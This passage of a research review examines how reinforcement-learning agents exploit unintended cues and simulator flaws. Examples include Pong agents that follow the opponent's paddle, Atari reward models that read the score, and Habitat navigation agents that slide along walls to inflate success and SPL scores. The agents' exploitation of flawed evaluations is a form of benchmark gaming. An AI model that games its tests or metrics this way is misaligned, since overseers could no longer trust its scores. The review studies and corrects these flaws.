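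The paper demonstrates this in a small gridworld called the Frozen T-Maze:

1. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal, which it won't see again but can remember.
2. It has to travel to the right and enter the goal of the same colour. The right goal earns +1, the wrong one costs 1, and every step costs 0.1.
3. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and a separate path after a purple one. From then on, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.
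4. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slide from one path to the other.

After sliding, an agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal, but one that goes by location will head for the wrong one. In ten training runs, the researchers trained PPO agents without ice and periodically tested them with it. The average return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to their preferred paths, a decline that could not be predicted from their return on the normal maze.

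To check the explanation, the researchers swapped only the remembered signal, from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities shifted. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the goals, where the agent has to choose between them. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start. The agent had learned to use the right cue, then stopped using it with further training. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for Sonic because it combines a change to the world with a change to the input, and both point to the same cue.

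Broader experience helped agents cope with the ice. DQN trains on a store of past episodes, so its data come from many earlier policies. It coped well when it stored 100,000 steps, but its performance on the ice declined when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline. In a second maze, the agent normally picks up a key on its way to a door, but the test starts it near the door without the key. Random actions weren't enough there. They probably seldom take an agent that far without passing the key.

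Both *Bad Habits* and *Breaking Habits* cite the Sonic results as evidence of policy confounding. That seems right for the timer, but the evidence is indirect because Song and colleagues tested their agents on new levels, whereas policy confounding should make agents fail even on a familiar level if something delays them. *Bad Habits* also leaves open how common the problem is outside small gridworlds.

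### Reward models that read the score

On-screen displays can also mislead a reward model, a network that learns to predict reward from what is on the screen. Researchers use reward models when they can't write down the reward themselves, and often train them on human judgements. An agent then trains on the model's predictions, so if the model relies on the wrong cue, the agent can learn the wrong goal.

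The agent's habits can also create these cues. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a gridworld where ripples in water disappear when the agent stops moving. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success perfectly, although stopping anywhere would calm the water. The researchers built this cue into the task deliberately. One version adds obstacles that sometimes stop the agent elsewhere, so the reward model can learn that calm water isn't the goal.

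In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models for two Atari games on the true rewards, using recordings of an expert agent. The most salient part of the screen was usually the ball in Breakout, but in Seaquest it was the score display, which surprised them.

The difference came from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it on the same step as the reward, so the model only has to detect that some pixels have changed, without reading the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to be useful.

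The researchers then removed the score from the screen. The Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. These results confirmed what the saliency maps had suggested. The claim about the Sonic timer still needs this kind of test.

They also trained PPO agents on the true reward and on the learned one, with and without the score on the screen. All the reward models had learned from screens that included the score. The agents earned these returns, measured by the true reward:

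| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | No | 934.0 | 540.0 |

In Seaquest, removing the score cut the return of the agent trained on the learned reward by 24% and that of the agent trained on the true reward by 47%, so the reward model doesn't clearly explain the drop. The noisy reward model was evidently still good enough to train on. Michaud and colleagues conclude that current methods can identify which features a reward model depends on but can't predict how much worse an agent will behave when those features change.

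They recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari games. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already blacked out the score in all seven of its Atari games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

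## Pong: following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

The misleading cue in Pong is the opponent's paddle. Researchers can black out a score display without changing the game, because nobody needs it to play, but the paddle is part of the game.

Pong is a simple version of table tennis. Each side has a paddle that moves up and down, and a player scores by hitting the ball past the other paddle. The first to 21 points wins, so an agent's score for a match, its points minus the opponent's, lies between −21 and 21. In the Atari version, the agent plays against a built-in opponent that moves its paddle up if the ball is above the paddle and down if the ball is below. The opponent does this even when the ball is moving away, so its paddle stays at almost the same height as the ball.

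In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the height of the opponent's paddle matches that of the ball. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data, was 99.6%. Two rank-based measures gave 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall).

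An agent can predict the ball's height from the opponent's paddle accurately enough to return the ball. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall and moves over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height were spread evenly over that range, a 99.6% correlation with the height of the opponent's paddle would let the agent estimate the ball's height with a typical error of about 4 pixels.

The correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle is probably a little lower in a good agent's matches than in a random player's, because a good agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent isn't, while a random player loses nearly every point. But the most important time for the agent is when the ball is coming towards it, and the opponent is still following the ball then.

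Ordinary testing can't show whether an agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, because every test match has the same opponent. Sticky actions don't help either, since they disrupt the agent's timing but don't change how the opponent plays.

### An agent with readable decisions

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut while testing a type of agent that they had designed to be easy to inspect, called a SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent). It chooses an action in three stages:

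1. It lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size. In these experiments, the list came from the game's memory, so it was almost free of errors.
2. It computes relations between the objects using functions that people can understand, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. It picks an action from these relations and properties. A small neural network learns to do this by reinforcement learning, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is this distance more than 15 pixels?"

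Anyone can follow the decision tree's path to a particular action. In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed largely to ignore the ball's position. This led the researchers to look more closely at the opponent, and they noticed that it follows the ball.

One suggested explanation is that the agent relied on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable guide. This might be true of agents that learn from the screen image, but it is less convincing for the SCoBots, which got the objects' positions from the game's memory.

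### Hiding and freezing the opponent

A decision tree shows how one unusual kind of agent works, so the researchers also tested ordinary deep agents, which choose actions directly from the picture. They used two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In the other, the opponent stays still after returning the ball, while the ball approaches the agent.

In normal Pong, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the deep agents, trained with PPO, averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for the usual human baseline and −20.7 for random play. When the opponent was hidden, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Several DQN agents did about as badly.

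The frozen opponent is a better test because it breaks only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball, while every object still looks normal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for six deep agents trained on normal Pong. C51, MDQN and i-DQN are refinements of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic agent with the deeper network also used in the Sonic experiments. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

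| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) |
| MDQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) |
| People | −15 (−18 to −10) | −12 (−17 to −6) |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily against an opponent that should have been easier to beat. This is strong evidence that they depended on the opponent's movements. They still did somewhat better than random play, so they may also have got some information from the ball.

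IMPALA's score hardly changed, which suggests that its agents weren't using the paddle in this way. An agent trained with PPO on images with the background removed also held up fairly well, scoring 18 in normal Pong and 12 against the frozen opponent. It could still see the opponent's paddle, so seeing the cue doesn't guarantee that an agent will depend on it. The experiments don't explain why these agents avoided the problem.

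A low score shows only that the agent plays badly when the opponent stops moving. A stricter test would record where the agent moves its paddle. If the agent lines its paddle up with the opponent's frozen paddle instead of the ball, it is following the opponent.

### An earlier suspicion

In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) described a problem very similar to the one Delfosse and colleagues later called "previously unknown". Neuwirth and Riley wanted to build an exhibit in which visitors could play Pong against a trained agent, so they wrote their own version of the game and programmed two opponents. One always tracked the ball, as the Atari opponent does, while the other tracked it only as it approached and moved up or down at random when the ball was moving away.

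Agents that trained against the first opponent often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds. But against the second opponent, or a person, they did no better than random play. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that these agents had used the opponent's paddle "as an additional indicator of ball position".

Much like the frozen opponent, their second opponent breaks the link between paddle and ball just when the agent has to get into position. The experiment isolates this cue less well, though, because the two opponents also play differently, and a person plays differently from both. An agent could have failed because it met situations that never came up in training. Neuwirth and Riley also considered this, and built another training environment in which the agent faces an empty goal and balls arrive from random positions.

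They also had a plausible explanation for why an agent might follow the paddle instead of the ball. Their network received the difference between successive frames, so a slow ball drawn in the same place in both frames would disappear. Shrinking the picture also made a small ball blink in and out of view. They fixed both faults but still wondered whether making the ball easier to see would remove the need to follow the paddle. When they increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6, the agent outperformed all their others and could compete with a person. This fits their explanation, but a bigger ball is also easier to hit.

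### Why the saliency maps looked fine

Delfosse and colleagues made saliency maps of their deep agents, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looks like what a good player would attend to, because a player needs to know where the ball is going, where their own paddle is, and where the opponent's paddle is in order to aim away from it.

The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle affected the agent's choices, but they couldn't show what the agent used it for. An agent that aims away from the opponent and one that uses the opponent to find the ball would both produce a bright spot on that paddle. The ball could also be bright in both cases, for example if the second agent uses it to judge when the shot will arrive. Unlike the Pong maps that led Greydanus and colleagues to suspect overfitting, these maps gave observers little reason to test the agent by changing the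 opponent.

### Removing the opponent from the agent's view

A SCoBot works from a list of objects, so its designers can delete one. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list and trained new agents. These agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

The second result is unsurprising because these agents never perceived the opponent, so making it invisible didn't change their input. The score of 17.5 is more informative. It shows that an agent can play Pong well without knowing where the opponent is, which the researchers attribute to steep shots that are hard to catch. They had also removed several other concepts, such as colour and speed, so the small difference from the earlier 17.2 is weak evidence about the effect of removing the opponent.

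Deleting the opponent entirely would be a bad idea in a game where its position matters. SCoBots allow a more limited change, in which the agent still sees the opponent but can't compute the vertical distance between the two paddles. Both changes require someone to know which concept is causing trouble, and an ordinary deep agent has no list of concepts to edit.

The researchers also gave the agent a reward bonus for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, and report that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent. The bonus sped up early learning too, cutting the steps an untrained agent needed to win a point from about 2,230 to about 820. It could also work for a deep agent, as long as the training program can read the ball's position.

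### A causal model that made the same mistake

A more ambitious solution would be for a program to work out for itself what causes what in the game. An agent that planned with this causal model shouldn't be misled by an opponent that merely follows the ball. COMET, a program described in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025), tries to recover such a model from the console's memory.

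COMET first looks for equations that link each object on the screen to a number in memory. For example, it might find that the ball's height equals some stored value s minus 14. It then looks for equations that describe how these values change from one step to the next, such as

s(next) = s + v

where v is another stored value, which turns out to be the ball's vertical speed. It repeats this until it has an equation for every relevant value, and finally asks a language model to label the values in plain English.

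COMET correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds from a single game of Pong, played by a person and lasting about 8,000 steps. But it also used the ball's vertical speed to explain how a paddle moves. Dillies and colleagues attribute this to the opponent, whose speed matches the ball's on the vast majority of steps. The opponent actually chooses which way to move by comparing the ball's height with its paddle's. A rule that simply matches the ball's speed fits nearly as well, and COMET's method of finding equations favours simple ones.

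COMET therefore made much the same mistake as the agents, even though it had exact readings from the game's memory and no flickering ball. Its data came only from watching the game, and in those data the paddle and the ball almost always moved together. Dillies and colleagues propose letting the program change the ball's speed itself and check directly whether the opponent's rule changes. They changed some memory values by hand to check other parts of the model, such as setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero and watching it move straight up and down. Another proposal is to have a language model choose the more sensible rule.

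They say that models like this reduce the danger of shortcuts, but they didn't train an agent on such a model. It is therefore still unknown whether a correct causal model would have prevented the Pong shortcut.

### Simplified versions of other games

To find out whether Pong was typical, Blüml and colleagues created HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. They couldn't edit the games' source code because it isn't public, so their software overwrites values in the console's memory during play. For example, it freezes the Pong opponent by returning its paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

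They tested agents on 17 of these games. The main text gives the number of variations as 30, but a figure caption and the list in the appendix both give 32. The agents were the six in the table above and several that receive objects instead of raw pictures, including SCoBots. None of them trained on the variations. Each score comes from 30 episodes, and the researchers discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging to limit the effect of extreme scores.

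To compare games, they calculated the change in performance as

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M and M′ are the player's scores in the normal and altered games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. A change of −100% means that the player has dropped to the level of random play. In Pong with the frozen opponent, this gives −85% for PPO and about +55% for people. But people improved only from −15 to −12, so the percentages hide the fact that PPO, even after its collapse, scored about as well as people did in normal Pong.

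Across all the variations combined, every type of agent did significantly worse. SCoBots declined least, with an overall drop of 20%. IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players, though it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 variations that the researchers also tested on people.

These are the scores in three other games, again with 95% confidence intervals:

| Game | Version | MDQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
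|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Normal | 34 (33–34) | 31 (30–31) | 33 (33–33) | 18 (12–22) |
| Freeway | Cars stopped | 0.4 (0–1) | 8 (0–20) | 35 (29–38) | 36 (32–39) |
| Kangaroo | Normal | 13,588 (12,581–14,012) | 13,525 (12,275–14,243) | 6,244 (4,200–8,181) | 460 (200–791) |
| Kangaroo | No dangers | 81 (50–100) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 2,431 (1,616–3,414) |
| Space Invaders | Normal | 6,183 (3,195–10,738) | 1,406 (1,179–1,668) | 11,514 (5,439–19,878) | 238 (148–338) |
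| Space Invaders | Shields moved 3 pixels | 820 (578–1,344) | 1,158 (919–1,385) | 8,252 (4,306–13,849) | 287 (175–436) |

Freeway looks like the most embarrassing failure, because getting the chicken across the road is trivial when every car is stopped. With the cars stopped, people doubled their score, but MDQN almost never got across.

But it isn't clear that MDQN had learned a shortcut. Another variation, "stop all cars edge", also stops the traffic, apparently with the cars at the edge of the screen. MDQN scored 40 there and PPO 39, better than either did in the normal game. Both can therefore cross when the cars are still, and the problem seems to be where the cars stop. An agent may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which works in normal traffic but leaves it waiting forever if the car never moves. Such an agent is responding to the cars, as its designers would want, but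 in a situation that never arose in training. IMPALA is harder to explain, because it did well in the first variation and scored only 11 in the second.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. When the monkeys were removed, the agents scored almost nothing. Delfosse and colleagues had already found the likely reason. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so the agents had learned to stay at the bottom and punch.

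This is good evidence that a high Kangaroo score doesn't mean an agent is trying to rescue the joey. But the fault is in the reward, which was higher for punching. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, their SCoBots completed the level.

The Space Invaders variation moves the player's protective shields 3 pixels to the right, a change that people may not notice. MDQN lost nearly 90% of its performance by the formula above. It may have been using the shields as landmarks for where to stand. PPO and IMPALA show no clear drop, since their intervals overlap.

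Some agents scored higher under a variation. In StarGunner, a shooting game, making the flying enemies stand still raised IMPALA's score from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents systematically fail on simpler tasks and consistently rely on shortcuts. Scores did drop on average, but "systematically" is too strong given these exceptions.

### What the comparison with people can show

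An agent might score lower on an altered game because the game is harder, not because the agent relied on a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes they expected people to handle easily, and checked this with an online study. They recruited 160 people and kept the data of 128 (another passage gives 134), after excluding those who had technical problems, stopped playing or didn't finish. Each person played one of 15 games, practising for 10 to 15 minutes, then playing the normal version for 15 minutes and one variation for another 15.

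People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They dipped slightly in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze. Only eight or nine people played each game, so the individual estimates are rough, and the confidence intervals for the two versions are clearly separate in only six games. Comparing the intervals this way is conservative because the same people played both versions. The argument depends only on people's scores not collapsing, and they mostly didn't.

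So most of these variations aren't much harder, at least for people. This answers the objection about difficulty, but the agents could still have failed because the game looked or behaved in an unfamiliar way.

Changing a game's colours can sharply reduce a deep agent's score. In Boxing, turning the player's boxer red cut PPO's score from 99 to −1. In River Raid, a change of colours cut it from 16,186 to 368. The original colour is arguably an unintended cue, though a person also tells the boxers apart by colour and simply adjusts when it changes. Agents that received the positions of objects instead of their colours were hardly affected, so the PPO agent's problem seems to have been recognising what was on the screen. Hiding the Pong opponent also changes the picture, and a deep agent might fail that test for the same reason, so the test with the frozen opponent is more convincing.

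The comparison also favours people in three ways. They always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Most were beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas many of the agents had been playing close to their best. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' weights were fixed.

Letting the agents learn for the same 15 minutes wouldn't make the comparison much fairer. At 60 frames per second, they would see 54,000 frames, and most of them had needed 200 million to learn the original game. They would probably improve very little, whether or not they had learned a shortcut. The study is good evidence that people adapt to small changes much faster than these agents do. To show that an agent relies on a shortcut, researchers still need to identify the cue and test it directly, as they did in Pong.

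## Indoor navigation in Habitat: sliding along walls

The Pong agents failed when researchers changed the game. Researchers can also test an agent meant for a robot by comparing its performance on a real robot with its performance in simulation. One such comparison exposed a flaw in Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots move through 3D scans of real buildings. Agents had learned to use the flaw, as they did with the bug in Q\*bert.

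### The task and its two scores

In point-goal navigation, the agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a goal given by its distance and direction. It has a camera and a sensor that reports its exact position and heading. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop. It succeeds if it uses the stop action within 20 cm of the goal before it runs out of steps.

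The success rate ignores the route, so researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's path. Suppose the shortest route is 8 m in each of three episodes. If the agent reaches the goal in 8 m in the first episode, reaches it in 10 m in the second, and fails in the third, it scores 1, 0.8 and 0. Its SPL is the average of these scores, 0.6.

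*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists several weaknesses of this score. An agent that stops just outside the target zone scores zero, just like one that never moves. The score also doesn't penalize turning on the spot or bumping into things.

### How sliding shortens a path

Habitat confines the agent to a map of the floor space where its body fits. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) describes two ways to handle a forward step that would leave this map. With sliding on, the simulator moves the agent back to the edge of the map, so it glides along the wall. With sliding off, the agent stays roughly where it was. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) traces sliding to game engines, where it makes a character smoother to control.

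Sliding can raise an agent's scores in two ways. It keeps the agent moving where a real robot would have stopped, which can turn a failure into a success. It can also reduce the recorded path length, because Habitat measures each step as a straight line from the agent's starting position to its ending position. If the agent slides 15 cm along one side of a box and 10 cm along the next, it has travelled 25 cm, but Habitat records only the 18 cm straight line through the corner of the box.

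If such savings reduce a 10 m path to a recorded 9 m, and the shortest route is 8 m, the episode's score rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The recorded path can even be impossibly short, but SPL doesn't show this because it divides by the larger of the recorded length p and the shortest route's length l. An impossibly short path therefore scores exactly 1, the same as a perfect one. Comparing p with l directly would have revealed paths shorter than l by more than the 20 cm allowed at the goal.

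### Nine models in a real room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether a model that beats another in Habitat would also beat it on a robot. They trained nine models by reinforcement learning, each for 500 million steps in scans of 72 buildings. They then tested the models in a 6.5 by 10 metre lab not used in training, with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements. They made a virtual copy of each arrangement from a 3D scan.

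Every model attempted each of five routes three times per arrangement, both in the simulated copy and on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the 405 matching simulated runs took less than a minute.

The comparison depends on reliable real-world measurements. The researchers tracked the robot's position with a laser scanner and checked its readings against a tape measure in 45 tests. The average error was about 7 cm, well within the 20 cm that defines success. The robot's own wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 cm, too much to determine whether it had reached the goal.

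Kadian and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the nine models' average scores in simulation and in reality. The closer it is to 1, the better the simulated scores predict the real ones.

| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

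The middle column uses the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, adjusted only to match the robot's size, camera and movements. With these settings, all but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

This mismatch prompted the researchers to look more closely, and they found agents cutting corners by sliding around obstacles. An unintentional flaw in the simulator allowed this, but the real robot can't do it because its bump sensors make it stop on contact.

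The robot runs alone weren't enough to identify the cause, since the simulation also differed from reality in its images and in how precisely the robot moved. Switching sliding off in the virtual copy and rerunning the same nine models gives better evidence. The two columns differ only in that setting, so the collision rule clearly accounts for much of the mismatch.

### What the challenge leaderboard couldn't show

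*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winner of the 2019 challenge reached an SPL of 0.948 with a depth camera and 0.805 with a colour camera alone. The challenge took place entirely in simulation, and the test buildings, though new to the agents, all had the same collision rule. The leaderboard therefore could not show which entries relied on sliding, or whether their ranking would hold on a robot.

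Kadian and colleagues suggest that the challenge entries would have done worse on a real robot. This is plausible, but they tested nine models of their own rather than the entries. The 2019 winner combined learned and classical methods, and may have depended on sliding more or less than their models did.

The organisers switched sliding off for the 2020 challenge, and the winning SPL fell to 0.21. They also removed the position sensor, added noise to the camera and the movements, and changed the robot's dimensions, so the drop does not show how much agents had relied on sliding. Deitke and colleagues report that an agent with a perfect position sensor can reach an SPL of 0.76 and a success rate of 99% under the new rules. Losing the sensor therefore probably explains most of the drop. In 2021, the winner reached an SPL of 0.74 without the sensor.

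### How the agents trained with sliding did on the robot

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their own results are much less dramatic. The table gives the SPL of all nine models on the robot and in the virtual copy of the room. "Noise" is the amount of random error in the agent's movements during training, where 1.0 is the full strength of a noise model based on measurements of the robot. "Estimated depth" means that a separate network estimated distances from a colour image.

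| Camera input | Training noise | Sliding in training | Real robot | Copy, sliding on | Copy, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.5 | Off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | 1.0 | Off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | 0.5 | Off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | 1.0 | Off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | 0.5 | Off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | 1.0 | Off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
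| Depth | 0 | On | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | 0 | On | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0 | On | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The three models trained with sliding scored 0.58 to 0.64 on the robot, in the middle of the group. Among the models that used only a colour image, the one trained with sliding scored highest by a wide margin.

This doesn't show that training with sliding is harmless, because the models trained with sliding were also the only ones trained without noise. No two of the nine models differed only in sliding, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

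A different test, in simulated houses and offices more cluttered than the lab, gives better evidence of reliance on sliding. Switching sliding off there lowered SPL by 0.24 to 0.31 for the three models trained with sliding, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 for the other six. This comparison has the same problem with training noise, though. Perhaps the lab had so few obstacles that an agent could often navigate it without sliding.

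The evidence that the simulator misranked models is stronger. With sliding on, the depth model trained with full noise scored highest in simulation, as it did on the robot. But it led two of the models trained with sliding by only 0.01 in simulation, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 on the robot. Anyone choosing between the three by their simulated scores would have considered them equally good.

### How much nine models can prove

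Nine points give only a rough estimate of a correlation. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. These intervals overlap, but the improvement could still be real, because both correlations use the same models and the same robot runs.

The improvement in SPL correlation from switching sliding off also depends heavily on one model. The estimated-depth model trained with half noise scored 0.37 in the copy but 0.53 on the robot. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the table are 0.79 with sliding on and 0.91 with sliding off, which reduces the improvement from 0.27 to 0.12.

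The 0.18 correlation for success is also an imprecise measure of how badly the simulator ranked the models. All but one of them succeeded nearly every time in simulation, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The low figure does show that the success rate no longer distinguished between models, which is a serious fault in a benchmark.

The real scores are also uncertain, because each comes from only 45 runs. In at least two of the nine pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order, the models' real scores were within 0.03 of each other, too close to tell which model was better.

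The correlations with sliding off are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and simulated noise and reported the one that best matched the robot. They didn't then test that combination on new models or in another room.

Correlations between simulated and real results can vary widely. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five models that control robot arms. In one simulator, the rank correlation with real results was 1.0 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0 when they changed the appearance of the scene. The simulator may be better at predicting the effect of reworded instructions, but with only five models, some of the difference could easily be chance.

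In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) switched sliding off so that agents couldn't exploit it. The pandemic kept them from using a robot, so they tested transfer from one simulated environment to another and cited the 2020 study as a reason to expect the findings to hold in reality. Switching sliding off was sensible, but the study's correlation from nine models in one room is weak support for testing only in simulation.

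### The same default setting five years later

Sliding remained on by default in Habitat, and it turned out to have inflated a result in a related task, image-goal navigation. In this task, the agent gets a photograph taken at the goal instead of a distance and direction, and must locate the goal by comparing the photograph with what it sees.

A system called FGPrompt had a reported success rate of 92% on this task, using a small network trained only by reinforcement learning. DEBiT, a much larger system, had a reported rate of 94%, but its visual part was first trained on pairs of images to estimate where one viewpoint lies relative to the other. FGPrompt's result suggested that this compute-heavy first stage was unnecessary and that an agent could learn to compare images from navigation rewards alone.

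In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) examined the published code of six navigation systems. Sliding was switched off in five and left on in the sixth, FGPrompt. They confirmed this by running FGPrompt's code with its recommended settings.

They then trained both kinds of agent themselves under identical conditions. The reward at each step was

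r = 10·(success) − (increase in distance to the goal) − 0.01

where "success" is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise, and the distance is the length of the shortest walkable route. The recorded path length doesn't appear in this reward or in the success rate. Any benefit from sliding must therefore come from the agent's ability to keep moving, rather than from the error in measuring its path.

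These are the success rates in buildings that the agents had not seen in training:

| Sliding in training | Sliding in test | Small network, rewards only | DEBiT, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Off | Off | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| On | Off | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| On, then further training with it off | Off | 65.7% | 79.6% |

With sliding on, the small network did almost as well as the pre-trained one, but with sliding off throughout, it was 50 percentage points behind (first two rows). Monaci and colleagues conclude that the recent success of small networks trained only on rewards was mostly due to sliding. The exact size of the drop depends on details of the network. A nearly identical network without the step that rearranges pixels fell from 83.2% to 44.6%.

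### What the agents had learned anyway

The third row is a better measure of reliance on sliding than the drop from 83.6% to 31.7%, which compares two separately trained agents. In the third row, the agent trained with sliding is the same and only the test changes. Its success rate fell by 29 points, to 54.6%. The other 23 points of the drop reflect how poorly the small network learned when it trained without sliding.

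DEBiT lost 31 points in the same test, slightly more than the small network, so pre-training didn't stop it from becoming dependent on sliding. But pre-training did allow DEBiT to also learn the task well with sliding off.

Some of the loss in both cases occurs because the task is harder with sliding off. An agent that touches a wall often gets stuck and has to turn to free itself, and even a careful agent may touch one occasionally. But Monaci and colleagues found that the small network trained with sliding mostly failed by running out of time, usually because it had got stuck far from the goal. This is what one would expect from an agent that had learned to push against walls and slide past them.

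Surprisingly, the agent trained with sliding did much better in the test without it than the agent trained without sliding. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that keeps getting stuck rarely reaches the goal, so it gets little practice comparing its view with the photograph.

To check this, they froze the visual part of each network and trained a small additional network on its output to estimate the relative position of the two viewpoints. The estimate was within 2 metres and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs when the agent had trained with sliding, and for 31.9% when it had trained without. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that a lack of practice near the goal was the cause.

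They also transferred only the visual part of the agent trained with sliding and retrained the rest with sliding off. This agent reached 38.5%, compared with 31.7% for the agent that had never trained with sliding. Transferring the whole agent and training it further raised the result to 65.7%. The agent had therefore learned useful skills alongside the shortcut, and sliding may be a reasonable aid in early training as long as it is turned off for later training and the test.

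The corrected results still favour pre-training, but by less than the first comparison suggests. The small network's best result without sliding was 16 points below DEBiT's, not 50.

### An unreported setting

The problem also affects agents that follow written instructions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table". Pham and colleagues ran six published agents on the same 1,839 episodes with sliding on and off, without retraining them. Success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points when sliding was off. OmniNav fell the most, from 67.5% to 31.4%, and dropped from first place to third. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results on this task, only three state which setting they used.

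The study is evidence about the test rather than about how agents learn to exploit it, because it doesn't present these agents as products of reinforcement learning. It links the lost successes to collisions. With sliding on, 38.5% to 56.8% of each agent's successful episodes included contact with an obstacle. Between 44% and 91% of those episodes failed once sliding was off, compared with 11% to 42% of the successful episodes without contact. The collision rule shouldn't affect an agent that touches nothing, so it is unclear why any of the episodes without contact failed. Variation between runs may explain some of the failures in both groups.

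A test without sliding can also be too harsh. Pham and colleagues disabled the routine that one agent, ETPNav, uses to get past a blocked step. They later gave five agents a simple safeguard that remembers where a forward step was blocked, checks the depth camera for obstacles, and turns the agent away. This recovered 49% to 81% of the success that the agents had lost, and brought OmniNav back up to 60.7%. Most of the gain came from episodes in which the agent had been stuck. These agents evidently could find their way to the goal but couldn't recover from a collision. A real robot with a similar safeguard might do much better than the scores without sliding suggest, but the researchers haven't tested the safeguard on a real robot.

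## GPU kernels: beating the benchmark's clock

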